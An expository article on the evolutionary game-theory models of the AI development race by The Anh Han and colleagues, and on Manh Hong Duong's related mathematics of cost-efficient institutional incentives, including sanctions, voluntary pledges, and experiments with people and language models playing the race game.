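# Manh Hong Duong and the evolutionary game models of the AI development race

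## The AI race model and the mathematics it uses

Manh Hong Duong is a professor of mathematics at the University of Birmingham. He completed a joint doctorate at Bath and Eindhoven in 2014, joined Birmingham in 2018 and became a full professor in 2024. Most of his work is in analysis and probability, on partial differential equations, systems of many interacting particles and non-equilibrium statistical physics. His university page, *Professor Hong Duong*, also lists evolutionary game theory among his fields. His usual co-author in that field is The Anh Han of Teesside University, with whom he has worked since about 2014.

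Han is also the lead author of a family of models of the "AI race", used to study when competing developers of artificial intelligence will cut corners on safety and when regulation helps. Duong did not help to build these models, although he and Han often publish together. The founding paper, *To regulate or not* (2019), is by Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts, and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. Duong's publications include neither this paper nor any other core race paper. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), Han lists the number of equilibria in random games and safety behaviour in a technology race as separate directions of his own research. Duong's long collaboration with him belongs to the first. Duong came to AI later, through models of regulation such as *Trust AI Regulation?* (2026), which he wrote with Han and nine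 others. Birmingham and Teesside University now each list a project called "Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty", which runs to 2027 and is funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Duong leads it at Birmingham and Han at Teesside.

The race paper had different funders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, and Portuguese and European research programmes also contributed. The Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) records a grant of 224,747 US dollars to Han for modelling how incentives affect compliance with safety agreements.

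### The race as a game

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread in a population when more successful ones attract more imitators. Researchers model players who each follow a simple rule, compare results and copy each other, and then work out which rule becomes common. In classical game theory, by contrast, they work out what a fully rational player would choose.

The players in the race model are AI development teams, which compete in pairs to be first to reach some powerful capability. Reaching it takes $W$ rounds of development at normal speed. Each round yields a benefit $b$ from intermediate products, which the two teams share in proportion to their speed. The team that finishes first wins a prize $B$, much larger than $b$, and teams that finish together split it.

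In every round a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE means following safety precautions, which costs $c$ and holds the team to speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and raises the speed to $s$, where $s$ is greater than 1, so a team that always plays UNSAFE needs only $W/s$ rounds. Each time a team plays UNSAFE, somebody detects it with probability $p_{fo}$, and the team earns nothing from that round. A team that always plays UNSAFE also has a probability $p_r$ of suffering a setback, or disaster, and losing everything it has gained. This probability is proportional to the share of rounds in which the team plays UNSAFE, so it falls to $p_r/2$ for a team that does so in half of its rounds.

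The payoffs for one round, before any disaster and leaving out the prize, are as follows.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE earns** | $\frac{b}{2}-c$ | $(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{s+1}+p_{fo}\,b-c$ |
| **UNSAFE earns** | $(1-p_{fo})\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $(1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

The top right entry is the payoff to a safe team with an unsafe rival. The safe team gets the smaller share of the market if the rival is not caught, and the whole market if it is. Take $b=4$, $c=1$, $s=1.5$ and no detection. Two safe teams then earn 1 each, two unsafe teams earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair the unsafe team earns 2.4 and the safe team 0.6. UNSAFE therefore earns more within a single round whatever the rival does, and only the risks of disaster and detection count against it.

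Han and colleagues give the teams three strategies. AS always plays SAFE, and AU always plays UNSAFE. CS, the conditionally safe strategy, starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's previous move. It adapts tit for tat, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, and represents firms that prefer to be careful but will not accept falling behind a careless rival.

The model compares strategies by their average payoff per round over a whole race. Two AS teams split the prize after $W$ rounds, which adds $B/2W$ per round to each team's payoff. An AU team racing an AS team wins the whole prize in $W/s$ rounds, which is worth $sB/W$ per round multiplied by $1-p_r$, the probability that the team keeps it. The AS team gets none of the prize. Two AU teams each get $sB/2W$ per round from the prize, multiplied by the same probability.

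### How a strategy takes over a population

Payoffs alone do not settle what a population will do, so the model needs a rule for imitation. Han and colleagues take a population of $Z$ teams, usually 100. From time to time a team with payoff $f_A$ compares itself with another whose payoff is $f_B$, and copies the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

$\beta$ is the selection intensity. At $\beta=0$, a team copies another with probability one half, regardless of their payoffs. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in most of the paper's figures, a team copies another whose payoff is 10 higher about 73% of the time. At very large values, a team is almost certain to imitate the strategy with the higher payoff. Because the rule is probabilistic, a worse strategy can spread through a finite population by chance.

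Suppose now that everybody plays $B$ and one newcomer plays $A$. The fixation probability is the chance that $A$ spreads until the whole population uses it:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+r_1+r_1r_2+\dots+r_1r_2\cdots r_{Z-1}}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the chance that the number of $A$ players falls from $j$ to $j-1$ in one step, divided by the chance that it rises to $j+1$. Under the copying rule above, $r_j$ is $e^{-\beta[P_A(j)-P_B(j)]}$, where $P_A(j)$ and $P_B(j)$ are the average payoffs of the two strategies when $j$ players use $A$. With $\beta=0$, every $r_j$ equals 1 and the formula gives $1/Z$, the value expected from chance alone.

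New strategies enter the model rarely, so each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population is therefore nearly always uniform: all AS, all AU or all CS. These three states form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. For example, the chance of moving from all-AU to all-AS is the chance that the next newcomer plays AS (one half, since two other strategies are available) times its fixation probability. The chain's stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state, and the paper's "frequency of AU" is the share spent in all-AU. This approximation is unreliable when two strategies can coexist in a stable mix. As the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) points out, the time to fixation then grows exponentially with population size, and a takeover practically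 never happens. AS and AU have no such stable mix in the short races discussed below.

A simpler test often replaces the full calculation. Divide the fixation probability of $A$ among $B$ players by that of $B$ among $A$ players. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is the exponential of $\beta$ times the summed payoff differences. In a large population that sum is positive when

$$\Pi_{A,A}+\Pi_{A,B}>\Pi_{B,A}+\Pi_{B,B},$$

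where $\Pi_{A,B}$ is the payoff of $A$ against $B$. Strategy $A$ is then risk-dominant: likelier to take over a population of $B$ than the reverse. In words, $A$ has to earn more than $B$ when half of the rivals play each. The selection intensity drops out of the condition, so the answer does not depend on how closely teams follow payoffs.

Neither Duong nor Han's group invented these methods. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco introduced the copying rule in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, along with the first closed formula for its fixation probability at any selection intensity. Martin Nowak, Drew Fudenberg and co-authors had worked on fixation in finite populations shortly before. The reduction to a chain of uniform populations comes from Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof, and risk dominance is an older concept from economics.

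### Short races: where the dilemma lies

The rest of the analysis depends on how long the race is. In the early regime, the prize is close, and its value per round, $B/W$, is much larger than the benefit $b$ earned in each round. The main result follows from two short derivations.

Ask first what is best for the population. If everybody is safe, each team earns about $B/2W$ per round. If everybody is unsafe, each earns about $(1-p_r)\,sB/2W$. The all-safe population does better when $1>(1-p_r)s$, which rearranges to

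$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

Then ask what imitation selects, using the risk-dominance test. AS collects $B/2W$ against its own kind and next to nothing against AU. AU collects $(1-p_r)\,sB/W$ against AS and half of that against itself, in total $(1-p_r)\,3sB/2W$. Safety passes the test when $1>3s(1-p_r)$, or

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

CS has the same threshold. It loses the race to AU just as AS does, because playing safe for one round puts it permanently behind, and retaliating afterwards recovers only a small payoff. Conditional cooperation, the usual remedy in repeated games, therefore has almost no effect when the race is short.

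The 3 in the second formula comes from the winner taking all. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half the prize against an unsafe one, while a safe team wins only half the prize, and only against another safe team. With $s=1.5$, the boundaries at 0.33 and 0.78 divide the possible risks into three zones. The innovation zone is below 0.33, where unsafe development spreads and also gives the population the highest payoff. The compliance zone is above 0.78, where safety spreads and gives the highest payoff. The dilemma zone is between them, where everybody would be better off safe but imitation drives everybody to be unsafe.

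The table illustrates the zones with average payoffs per round, calculated from the full payoff formulas. It uses the paper's standard settings for a short race ($b=4$, $c=1$, $s=1.5$, $B=10{,}000$, $W=100$, detection probability 0.5).

| Disaster risk $p_r$ | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one | Safe team against an unsafe one | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 | innovation |
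| 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 | dilemma |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 | compliance |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe teams get 51 each, either could get 60.5 by defecting, and if both defect they get 30.6 each. In the bottom row, a team that defects from a safe pair loses most of its payoff, but a lone safe team among unsafe ones earns only 1.8 against their 7.7. Both norms are therefore self-sustaining, and safety gives the higher payoff only once roughly one team in seven has adopted it. Duong's equilibrium analysis is about counting break-even mixes of this kind. The game changes from the first structure to the second at $p_r=1-1/(2s)$, or 0.67 for $s=1.5$, which is inside the dilemma zone. In the upper part of that zone, a safe norm would hold once established, while in the lower part any single team would gain by breaking it. This difference, which the three-zone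 map does not show, seems to matter for how long a regulator would have to keep pushing for safety.

Han and colleagues conclude that restraining unsafe work raises welfare only in the dilemma zone. It changes nothing in the compliance zone and lowers welfare in the innovation zone, so they are cautious about regulating the race. The group's follow-up papers study sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments as possible ways to improve outcomes in the dilemma zone without doing damage in the innovation zone. Welfare in these results means the average payoff of the developers, and excludes the effects of a disaster on customers, bystanders and anyone else.

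More competitors make things worse. Suppose $N$ teams race at once. The all-safe population still beats the all-unsafe one above $1-1/s$, because both kinds of population split the prize $N$ ways. But the upper boundary moves to

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{N H_N s},\qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N.$$

For two teams, $N H_N$ is 3, which gives the earlier formula. At $s=1.5$, the boundary rises from 0.78 for two teams to 0.94 for five. It approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the compliance zone shrinks towards zero. This happens because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger field is more likely to contain one.

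### Long races: where the dilemma can reverse

In the late regime $W$ is so large that the final prize hardly matters per round, and teams live off the benefit $b$. Speed then drops out of the welfare comparison, since two equally fast teams split the market evenly at any speed. All-safe beats all-unsafe when

$$p_r>1-\frac{b-2c}{b(1-p_{fo}^2)}.$$

With $b=4$, $c=1$ and a detection probability of 0.5, this threshold is one third. Yet under the same settings AS is risk-dominant over AU at every level of disaster risk, because the safe team takes the whole market when the unsafe team is detected, which happens half of the time. For risks below one third, the population therefore settles on safety even though its members would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that in this range a policy-maker should promote risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

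This is the model's most surprising result, and it deserves more suspicion than the early-regime one. Part of it depends on CS. Without any detection, the formulas in the preprint make CS risk-dominant over AU once $p_r$ exceeds 0.25, but all-safe becomes the better outcome only above 0.5, so teams are again "too safe" between those values. However, the formulas omit the factor $1-p_r$ from the payoff of CS against AU, although CS plays UNSAFE against AU in every round but the first and should bear nearly the full risk. Including the factor moves the CS threshold to 0.5, the same as the welfare boundary, and removes that range. The reversal that comes from AS and detection remains after this correction, but it still depends on counting only developers' payoffs, which treats a skipped precaution that harms outsiders as pure gain.

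### What the model leaves out

All teams in the model start from the same point, face the same costs, and advance at the same speed when they choose the same move, so none begins with more computing power or a two-year lead. The length of the race is also fixed. Han and colleagues concede that this is doubtful, since a string of detected violations or a loss of public trust in AI could lengthen the race. They add that a target such as human-level general AI would probably need the results of several races with different time-scales, while the model has only one.

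The objection they answer at most length is that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. In an extension, a safe team also loses a fraction $\gamma$ of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. The early-regime boundaries do not move, but this only partly answers the objection. A safe team that has lost a short race has almost nothing left to lose, so reducing its payoff barely changes the comparison. Two unsafe teams still suffer only their own disasters in the extended model, and people outside the race still suffer none. In long races, shared risk makes AU more common, because safe teams now lose payoff when their rivals have disasters. By the model's measure of welfare this is an improvement, because it shrinks the zone in which teams are too safe.

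Whether there is a race at all is a separate question. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, calls it an "alleged AI race" and invokes the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that a belief can become real through its consequences. On this view, firms that think they are racing will behave as if they were. The argument supports the existence of competitive pressure, but gives less support to the assumption of a winner-takes-all prize, on which the early-regime boundaries depend. Han's position on this point has since shifted somewhat. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the focus on winner-takes-all scenarios and arms races among the field's gaps. It notes that open and proprietary models may continue to coexist in different niches, and that laboratories could share safety benchmarks or even profits.

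In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in the race. They recruited participants online to play it in pairs, with $s=1.5$, a prize of 100 and the round payoffs worked out above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). The maximum disaster risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and the analysis covered 338 participants. The races lasted nine rounds on average, so the early-regime boundaries apply only loosely, but 60% and 90% should fall on different sides of the upper one. Participants chose UNSAFE about equally often at both levels, contrary to the pre-registered hypothesis. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's unsafe move in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to play UNSAFE more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was significant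 only when the analysis controlled for a player's opening move ($p=0.048$, against 0.113 without it). Neither finding was pre-registered.

People do seem to act conditionally, as CS assumes, but many did not open with SAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add a fourth strategy, which opens with UNSAFE and copies the rival from then on. They note that earlier race models often leave it out. When imitation follows payoffs closely, this strategy dominates in their revised model at 60% risk, and CS dominates at 90%. To fit what participants did, they had to lower the selection intensity to 0.01, where payoffs have little influence on who copies whom.

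## Sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments in the race model

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts followed their race paper with two papers on how to get developers out of the dilemma zone, where everyone would earn more by being safe but unsafe development spreads. Duong did not co-author either. The first, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2021, covers sanctions and rewards, and the second, published in *Technology in Society* in 2022, covers voluntary pledges.

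### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add two strategies, PS and RS, to AS and AU. Both let developers change one another's speed. PS always plays SAFE and punishes a rival for an UNSAFE move, which lowers the rival's speed by $s_\beta$ and the punisher's own by $s_\alpha$ from the next round. RS always plays SAFE and rewards a rival for a SAFE move, which raises the rival's speed by $s_\beta$ and lowers the rewarder's own by $s_\alpha$. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to collaborate, and a rewarder might share knowledge or staff.

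Suppose that a sanction costs the punisher as much as the offender, so that both lose the same amount of speed $d$. The unsafe team still wins, but it now needs $r=(W-d)/(s-d)$ rounds, so the prize is worth less per round. In a short race, PS is risk-dominant over AU when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}\approx 1-\frac{1}{3s-2d}.$$

(The preprint prints $2Wr$ instead of $2W/r$, but the inequality just before it gives $2W/r$.) At $s=1.5$, the threshold is 0.78 with no sanction and 0.60 with $d=1$. It falls to 0.33, the lower edge of the dilemma zone, as $d$ approaches 1.5 and both teams slow to a stop.

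In most cooperation games, punishment helps only if it lowers the punisher's payoff much less than the target's. In the race model it helps even when it slows both teams equally, because a safe team facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and gives up little by slowing down further. This result depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes a late prize worth less than an early one. Sanctions reduce unsafe development but don't end it. Once no always-unsafe (AU) teams are left, safe teams that punish (PS) behave identically to safe teams that don't (AS), so AS can replace PS by chance, and AU can then invade again.

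Punishment causes a different problem when it slows the punisher much less than its target. If $s_\beta-s_\alpha$ is larger than the speed advantage $s-1$, the punisher ends up faster than the team it punishes and wins the prize. With $s_\alpha=0.3$ and $s_\beta=1$, a punisher moves at 0.7 and an AU team at 0.5. Under the paper's payoffs, PS is then risk-dominant over AU at every level of disaster risk, even zero. At a risk of 0.2, which is in the innovation zone, punishers can take over a population and reduce its earnings from about 61 per round to 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator who also counted harm to outsiders would draw a smaller innovation zone.

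Rewards work under a narrower condition. RS is risk-dominant over AU when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s},$$

so a reward improves on plain AS only if it adds more speed than it costs. With $s_\alpha=1.5$ and $s_\beta=3$, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44, and at a risk of 0.75 unsafe development was rarer with rewards than with sanctions of the same size. For most other values in the dilemma zone, sanctions did at least as well. RS itself stays rare, because AS teams accept rewards without giving any and so displace it. In the innovation zone AU then displaces AS, which is why rewards cause no over-regulation there. When both PS and RS are available, PS tends to displace RS and the outcome resembles that of sanctions alone.

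Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risk is unknown, and that sanctions suit technologies that are clearly high-risk, such as new aircraft and medical products. Their case for rewards seems incomplete because they assume that unsafe development is the best outcome in the innovation zone, but efficient rewards change which outcome is best. With the values above, two RS teams would each advance at 2.5 and earn about 126 per round, whereas two unsafe teams earn 77 even with no risk of disaster. Losing the rewarders to free-riders therefore greatly reduces payoffs by the model's own measure.

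### Pledges that a developer can decline

A regulator choosing between sanctions and rewards needs an estimate of the risk, but early in a technology's life there is little data for one. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without the estimate. Before the race, each of the two teams either pledges to play SAFE in every round, at a small cost, or declines. The pledges take effect only if both teams make them. A team is sanctioned only if it breaks a pledge that has taken effect, and the sanction again lowers its speed by $s_\beta$. Either the other team imposes the sanction, lowering its own speed by $s_\alpha$, or an outside institution does.

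The version with sanctions by the other team has five strategies.

| Strategy | Pledges? | Move if both pledge | Move otherwise | Punishes a broken pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AS-in** | yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | no |
| **PS** | yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | yes |
| **AU-in** | yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | no |
| **AS-out** | no | – | SAFE | no |
| **AU-out** | no | – | UNSAFE | no |

PS plays UNSAFE against a team that declines to pledge, so when PS meets AU-out, both develop unsafely and earn the same. The contest between them therefore depends only on what each strategy earns against itself. Two PS teams get $B/2W$ each per round from the prize, and two AU-out teams get $(1-p_r)\,sB/2W$ each. Leaving aside the cost of pledging, PS is risk-dominant when $p_r>1-1/s$, the same condition under which safety is better for the population. AU-out spreads below that risk and PS spreads above it, without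 anyone having to measure the risk.

Enforcement matters because AU-in pledges and then cheats. Against AS-in, which never punishes, AU-in takes the whole prize, and the risk threshold for safety rises back to 0.78 at $s=1.5$. A sanction with $s_\alpha=s_\beta=1$ lowers the threshold to 0.60, so false pledges can still be advantageous at risk levels between 0.33 and 0.60. With $s_\alpha=0.3$ and $s_\beta=1$, they are not advantageous at any level of risk.

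The full calculations with all five strategies follow this pattern. AU-out is the most common strategy in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out in the upper part and in the compliance zone. At a risk of 0.6, the option to pledge makes unsafe behaviour rarer than punishment alone does for most values of $s_\alpha$ and $s_\beta$. At risks of 0.75 and 0.9, safe behaviour dominates with or without pledges. The results hold for selection intensities from 0.1 to 10. *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short summary by Han, Santos and colleagues, maps unsafe behaviour with no incentives, with sanctions on everyone and with sanctions only for broken pledges. Unsafe behaviour falls in the dilemma zone and stays common in the innovation zone only in the last map. Han and colleagues' claim of good outcomes "in all scenarios"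 of a short race is too strong, since some cheats survive when sanctions are inefficient.

Developers who decline to pledge face no sanction. Han and colleagues call their unsafe behaviour "honest". In the innovation zone, these developers take over and everyone earns more. In the dilemma zone, they lose out because willing pledgers respond to them by developing unsafely too. At a risk of 0.6, each team in such a pair earns about 31 per round, compared with 51 in a pair that keeps a pledge. This is an uncomfortable form of discipline, because the pressure on a team that declines comes from a second unsafe developer, and outsiders bear any harm the two cause. The model has only two teams in each race. If a pledge among five teams needed all five to agree, a single refusal would cancel it for the rest. Han and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

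Sanctions from an institution give similar results. In the dilemma zone, lowering a cheat's speed by 1 works better than lowering it by 0.5, which merely cancels the advantage of being unsafe when $s=1.5$. The institution in the model spends nothing on sanctions and has no interests of its own. Duong and Han drop both simplifications in other work.

### The legal force of safety commitments in 2026

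The model assumes that somebody can punish a broken pledge hard enough to make cheating unprofitable. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, partly supports this assumption. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation. But the law has gaps. In September 2026, Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that an incident involving OpenAI fell outside it.

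The penalty is also a fine, which, unlike the sanction in the model, does not slow the offender. In a short race the winner's prize is so large that a fixed fine deters cheating only if it is of a similar size, and a million dollars is unlikely to be enough. A large developer in California also cannot decline to pledge, as AU-out does. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that developers design their own safety practices under the law. A developer that wants to keep its freedom can therefore promise little, a choice the model does not include.

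### The race game with people and language models

Two 2026 studies, neither co-authored by Duong, observed players in the race game. Neither included sanctions or pledges, so they test the behaviour that the remedies rely on, not the remedies themselves. The first is the July experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han described earlier, which 340 of 471 recruits completed. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced further won the prize, and only a winner or a tied player could suffer a disaster. The researchers originally planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and added the 10% condition after seeing that behaviour did not match the model.

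In the second study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had language models play against copies of themselves under the same rules. The table gives the percentage of UNSAFE moves at each maximum risk, rounded to the nearest whole number. The top row is the evolutionary model's prediction when imitation follows payoffs closely. The figures for people leave out the first round.

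| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| **People** | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Participants played UNSAFE significantly more often at 10% risk than at either higher level, but the sharp switch to safety that the theory predicts between 60% and 90% did not appear. A separate measure of each participant's appetite for risk did not predict their moves. Participants tended to match a rival's UNSAFE move, and pledges in the model rely on a similar response, since players willing to pledge turn unsafe when a rival declines.

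The effect of falling behind was only borderline significant, and it depends on the previous round. In the specification where it reaches significance, each step behind raises the odds of an UNSAFE move by about a third, but this estimate applies only after a round in which both players played SAFE. If the player's own last move was UNSAFE, the estimate changes sign, and players who are ahead are more likely to play UNSAFE again.

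The analysis accompanying the experiment also shows a weakness in the original theory: earlier race models omitted the strategy of opening with UNSAFE and then copying the rival. This strategy beats always playing SAFE by half a step, so always playing SAFE is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the single UNSAFE move carries a 10% risk of disaster and secures the whole prize. A monitor of pledges who misses one violation in a close race may therefore miss the one that decides it.

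The language models differ more from one another than the theory or the human data would suggest. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, playing UNSAFE almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Individual people also varied far more than separate runs of the same model. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, people appeared in all eleven groups, while the runs of Claude Opus 5 all fell into two.

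The language models also differ in what influences their moves. In statistical models fitted to predict the next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. For most language models, instructions had a much larger effect than the stakes. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of UNSAFE moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

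In races with three to five players, UNSAFE play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although the theory predicts that safety is harder to sustain in a larger field. This is weak evidence against the theory, because each condition had only ten races and the payoffs and prompts changed with group size. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not among those compared above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

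## Duong's work on the cost of incentives

In the race model, an institution can sanction unsafe developers without spending anything. In *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, Duong and Han (2021) look for the incentive payment that secures a minimum level of cooperation at the lowest expected total cost. Their players are generic cooperators and defectors, not AI developers.

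### The institution's problem

The players meet in pairs in the donation game. A cooperator pays $c$ to give its partner a larger benefit $b$, and a defector gives nothing. In a population of $N$, a cooperator earns less than a defector by the same amount however many cooperators there are:

$$\delta=-\left(c+\frac{b}{N-1}\right).$$

The second term arises because a cooperator cannot donate to itself, so it meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. The gap is also constant in the public goods game, in which groups contribute to a common pool, and the results cover both games.

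The institution either pays $\theta$ to every cooperator or spends $\theta$ on every defector to lower its payoff by $\theta$. Both change the gap to $\delta+\theta$. Players copy each other by the same rule as in the race model, so when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs and one of them switches, the switch favours cooperation with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\theta+\delta)}}.$$

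Suppose the institution wants the population to be all-cooperator for at least a share $\omega$ of the time in the long run. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is $e^{\beta(N-1)(\delta+\theta)}$, which gives a minimum payment of

$$\theta_0=\frac{1}{(N-1)\beta}\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}-\delta.$$

For a target of one half, the payment has to close the payoff gap exactly.

The total cost also depends on how long the population stays mixed. Let $n_{ki}$ be the expected number of steps with $i$ cooperators after a start with $k$. A newcomer is equally likely to be a lone cooperator among defectors or a lone defector among cooperators, so the expected cost of rewards is

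$$E_r(\theta)=\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}i\,(n_{1i}+n_{N-1,i}).$$

For punishment, $N-i$ replaces the factor $i$. The sum leaves out uniform populations, so the institution stops paying rewards once everybody cooperates. This omission makes sense for punishment, since nobody is left to punish at that point, but it makes rewards look cheaper than a permanent subsidy would be.

### A population of three

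With three players, the only mixed states have one or two cooperators. In either state, the number of cooperators rises with probability $\frac{2}{9}p$ per step and falls with probability $\frac{2}{9}(1-p)$. Each visit to a mixed state therefore lasts 4.5 steps on average.

Start with one cooperator. The population moves up to two with probability $p$, and from there it returns to one with probability $1-p$. The expected number of stays with one cooperator is therefore $1/(1-p(1-p))$, and the expected number with two is $p$ times that. After a start with two cooperators, the figures are $1/(1-p(1-p))$ stays with two and $1-p$ times that with one. The institution pays $\theta$ per step in the first state and $2\theta$ in the second, so

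$$E_r=\frac{\theta}{2}\cdot\frac{4.5}{1-p(1-p)}\,\big[(2-p)+2(1+p)\big]=\frac{9\theta}{4}\cdot\frac{4+p}{1-p(1-p)}.$$

In their preprint, *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (2021), Duong and Han write the same cost as

$$E_r=\frac{9\theta}{4}\left(5+\frac{4e^x-1}{1+e^x+e^{2x}}\right),\qquad x=\beta(\theta+\delta).$$

Substituting $p=e^x/(1+e^x)$ turns one formula into the other. When copying is random, $p$ is one half and the cost is $13.5\,\theta$, which matches their general limit for weak selection, $N^2\theta\,(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{N-1})$. The cost falls to $9\theta$ when defection always wins and to $11.25\,\theta$ when cooperation always wins, because a one-sided contest ends sooner.

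The same steps for punishment give $5-p$ in place of $4+p$. Rewards are therefore cheaper than punishment when $p$ is below one half and more expensive when it is above. Duong and Han prove that, for any population size, the cheaper option switches from rewards to punishment at $\theta=-\delta$. An institution usually has to pay more than $-\delta$ for cooperation to prevail, so by this measure it should punish.

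### The critical selection intensity

Raising $\theta$ costs more per cooperator but can end the mixed period sooner. Which effect dominates depends on the selection intensity $\beta$. In the three-player case, write $u=e^x$ and set the derivative of the cost to zero. The turning points satisfy

$$\beta|\delta|=\frac{(u+1)(5u+4)(u^2+u+1)}{u(4u^2-2u-5)}-\ln u.$$

(The preprint gives half this denominator, but its numerical results agree with the version here.) Where the denominator is positive, the right-hand side is at least 10.93, so the critical intensity is $\beta^*=10.93/|\delta|$. At or below this intensity, a higher payment never lowers the total cost, so the institution should pay the minimum, $\theta_0$. Above it, as the payment increases, the total cost rises, falls to a local minimum at some payment $\theta_2$, and rises again. If $\theta_0$ is above $\theta_2$, the best payment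 is $\theta_0$. Otherwise, it is whichever of the two has the lower total cost.

Duong and Han's example has $b=1.8$ and $c=1$, so $\delta=-1.9$ and $\beta^*=5.75$. At $\beta=10$, the local minimum is at $\theta_2=2.16$.

| Target for cooperation | Minimum payment $\theta_0$ | Total cost at $\theta_0$ | Best payment | Total cost at best payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | 23.6 | 1.85 | 23.6 |
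| 70% | 1.94 | 26.4 | 2.16 | 25.6 |
| 99.9999% | 2.59 | 29.2 | 2.59 | 29.2 |

In the middle row, paying each cooperator 11% more lowers the total by 3% and raises long-run cooperation from 70% to about 99%. A payment that barely closes the gap leaves the two strategies evenly matched, so the institution keeps paying while the population drifts between them.

For larger populations, Duong and Han prove that a critical intensity always exists. They prove the rise, fall and rise only up to some population size, which is at least 100 according to their numerical checks, and conjecture it for all sizes. With 50 players, the critical intensity in this game is 3.04. At an intensity somewhat above that, $\theta_2$ was the best payment for every target between 1% and 99%.

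### Extensions with Durbac

Duong and Han extended the analysis with Calina Durbac, also of Birmingham, in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022), which appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Biology* in 2023. In their model, the institution either rewards all cooperators or punishes all defectors at each step, whichever is cheaper. Long-run cooperation doesn't change, because rewards and punishments close the payoff gap by the same amount. With three players and equally efficient incentives, the institution pays to reward or punish only one player in either mixed state, and the cost under random copying falls from $13.5\,\theta$ to $9\theta$. The hybrid scheme also has a critical selection intensity.

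Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, study an institution that pays rewards only while there are at most $t$ cooperators, since cooperation may survive unaided once it is common. The minimum payment becomes $(N-1)/t$ times larger because the institution pays in fewer states. For $t=1$, they prove that the total cost never falls as the payment rises, whatever the selection intensity.

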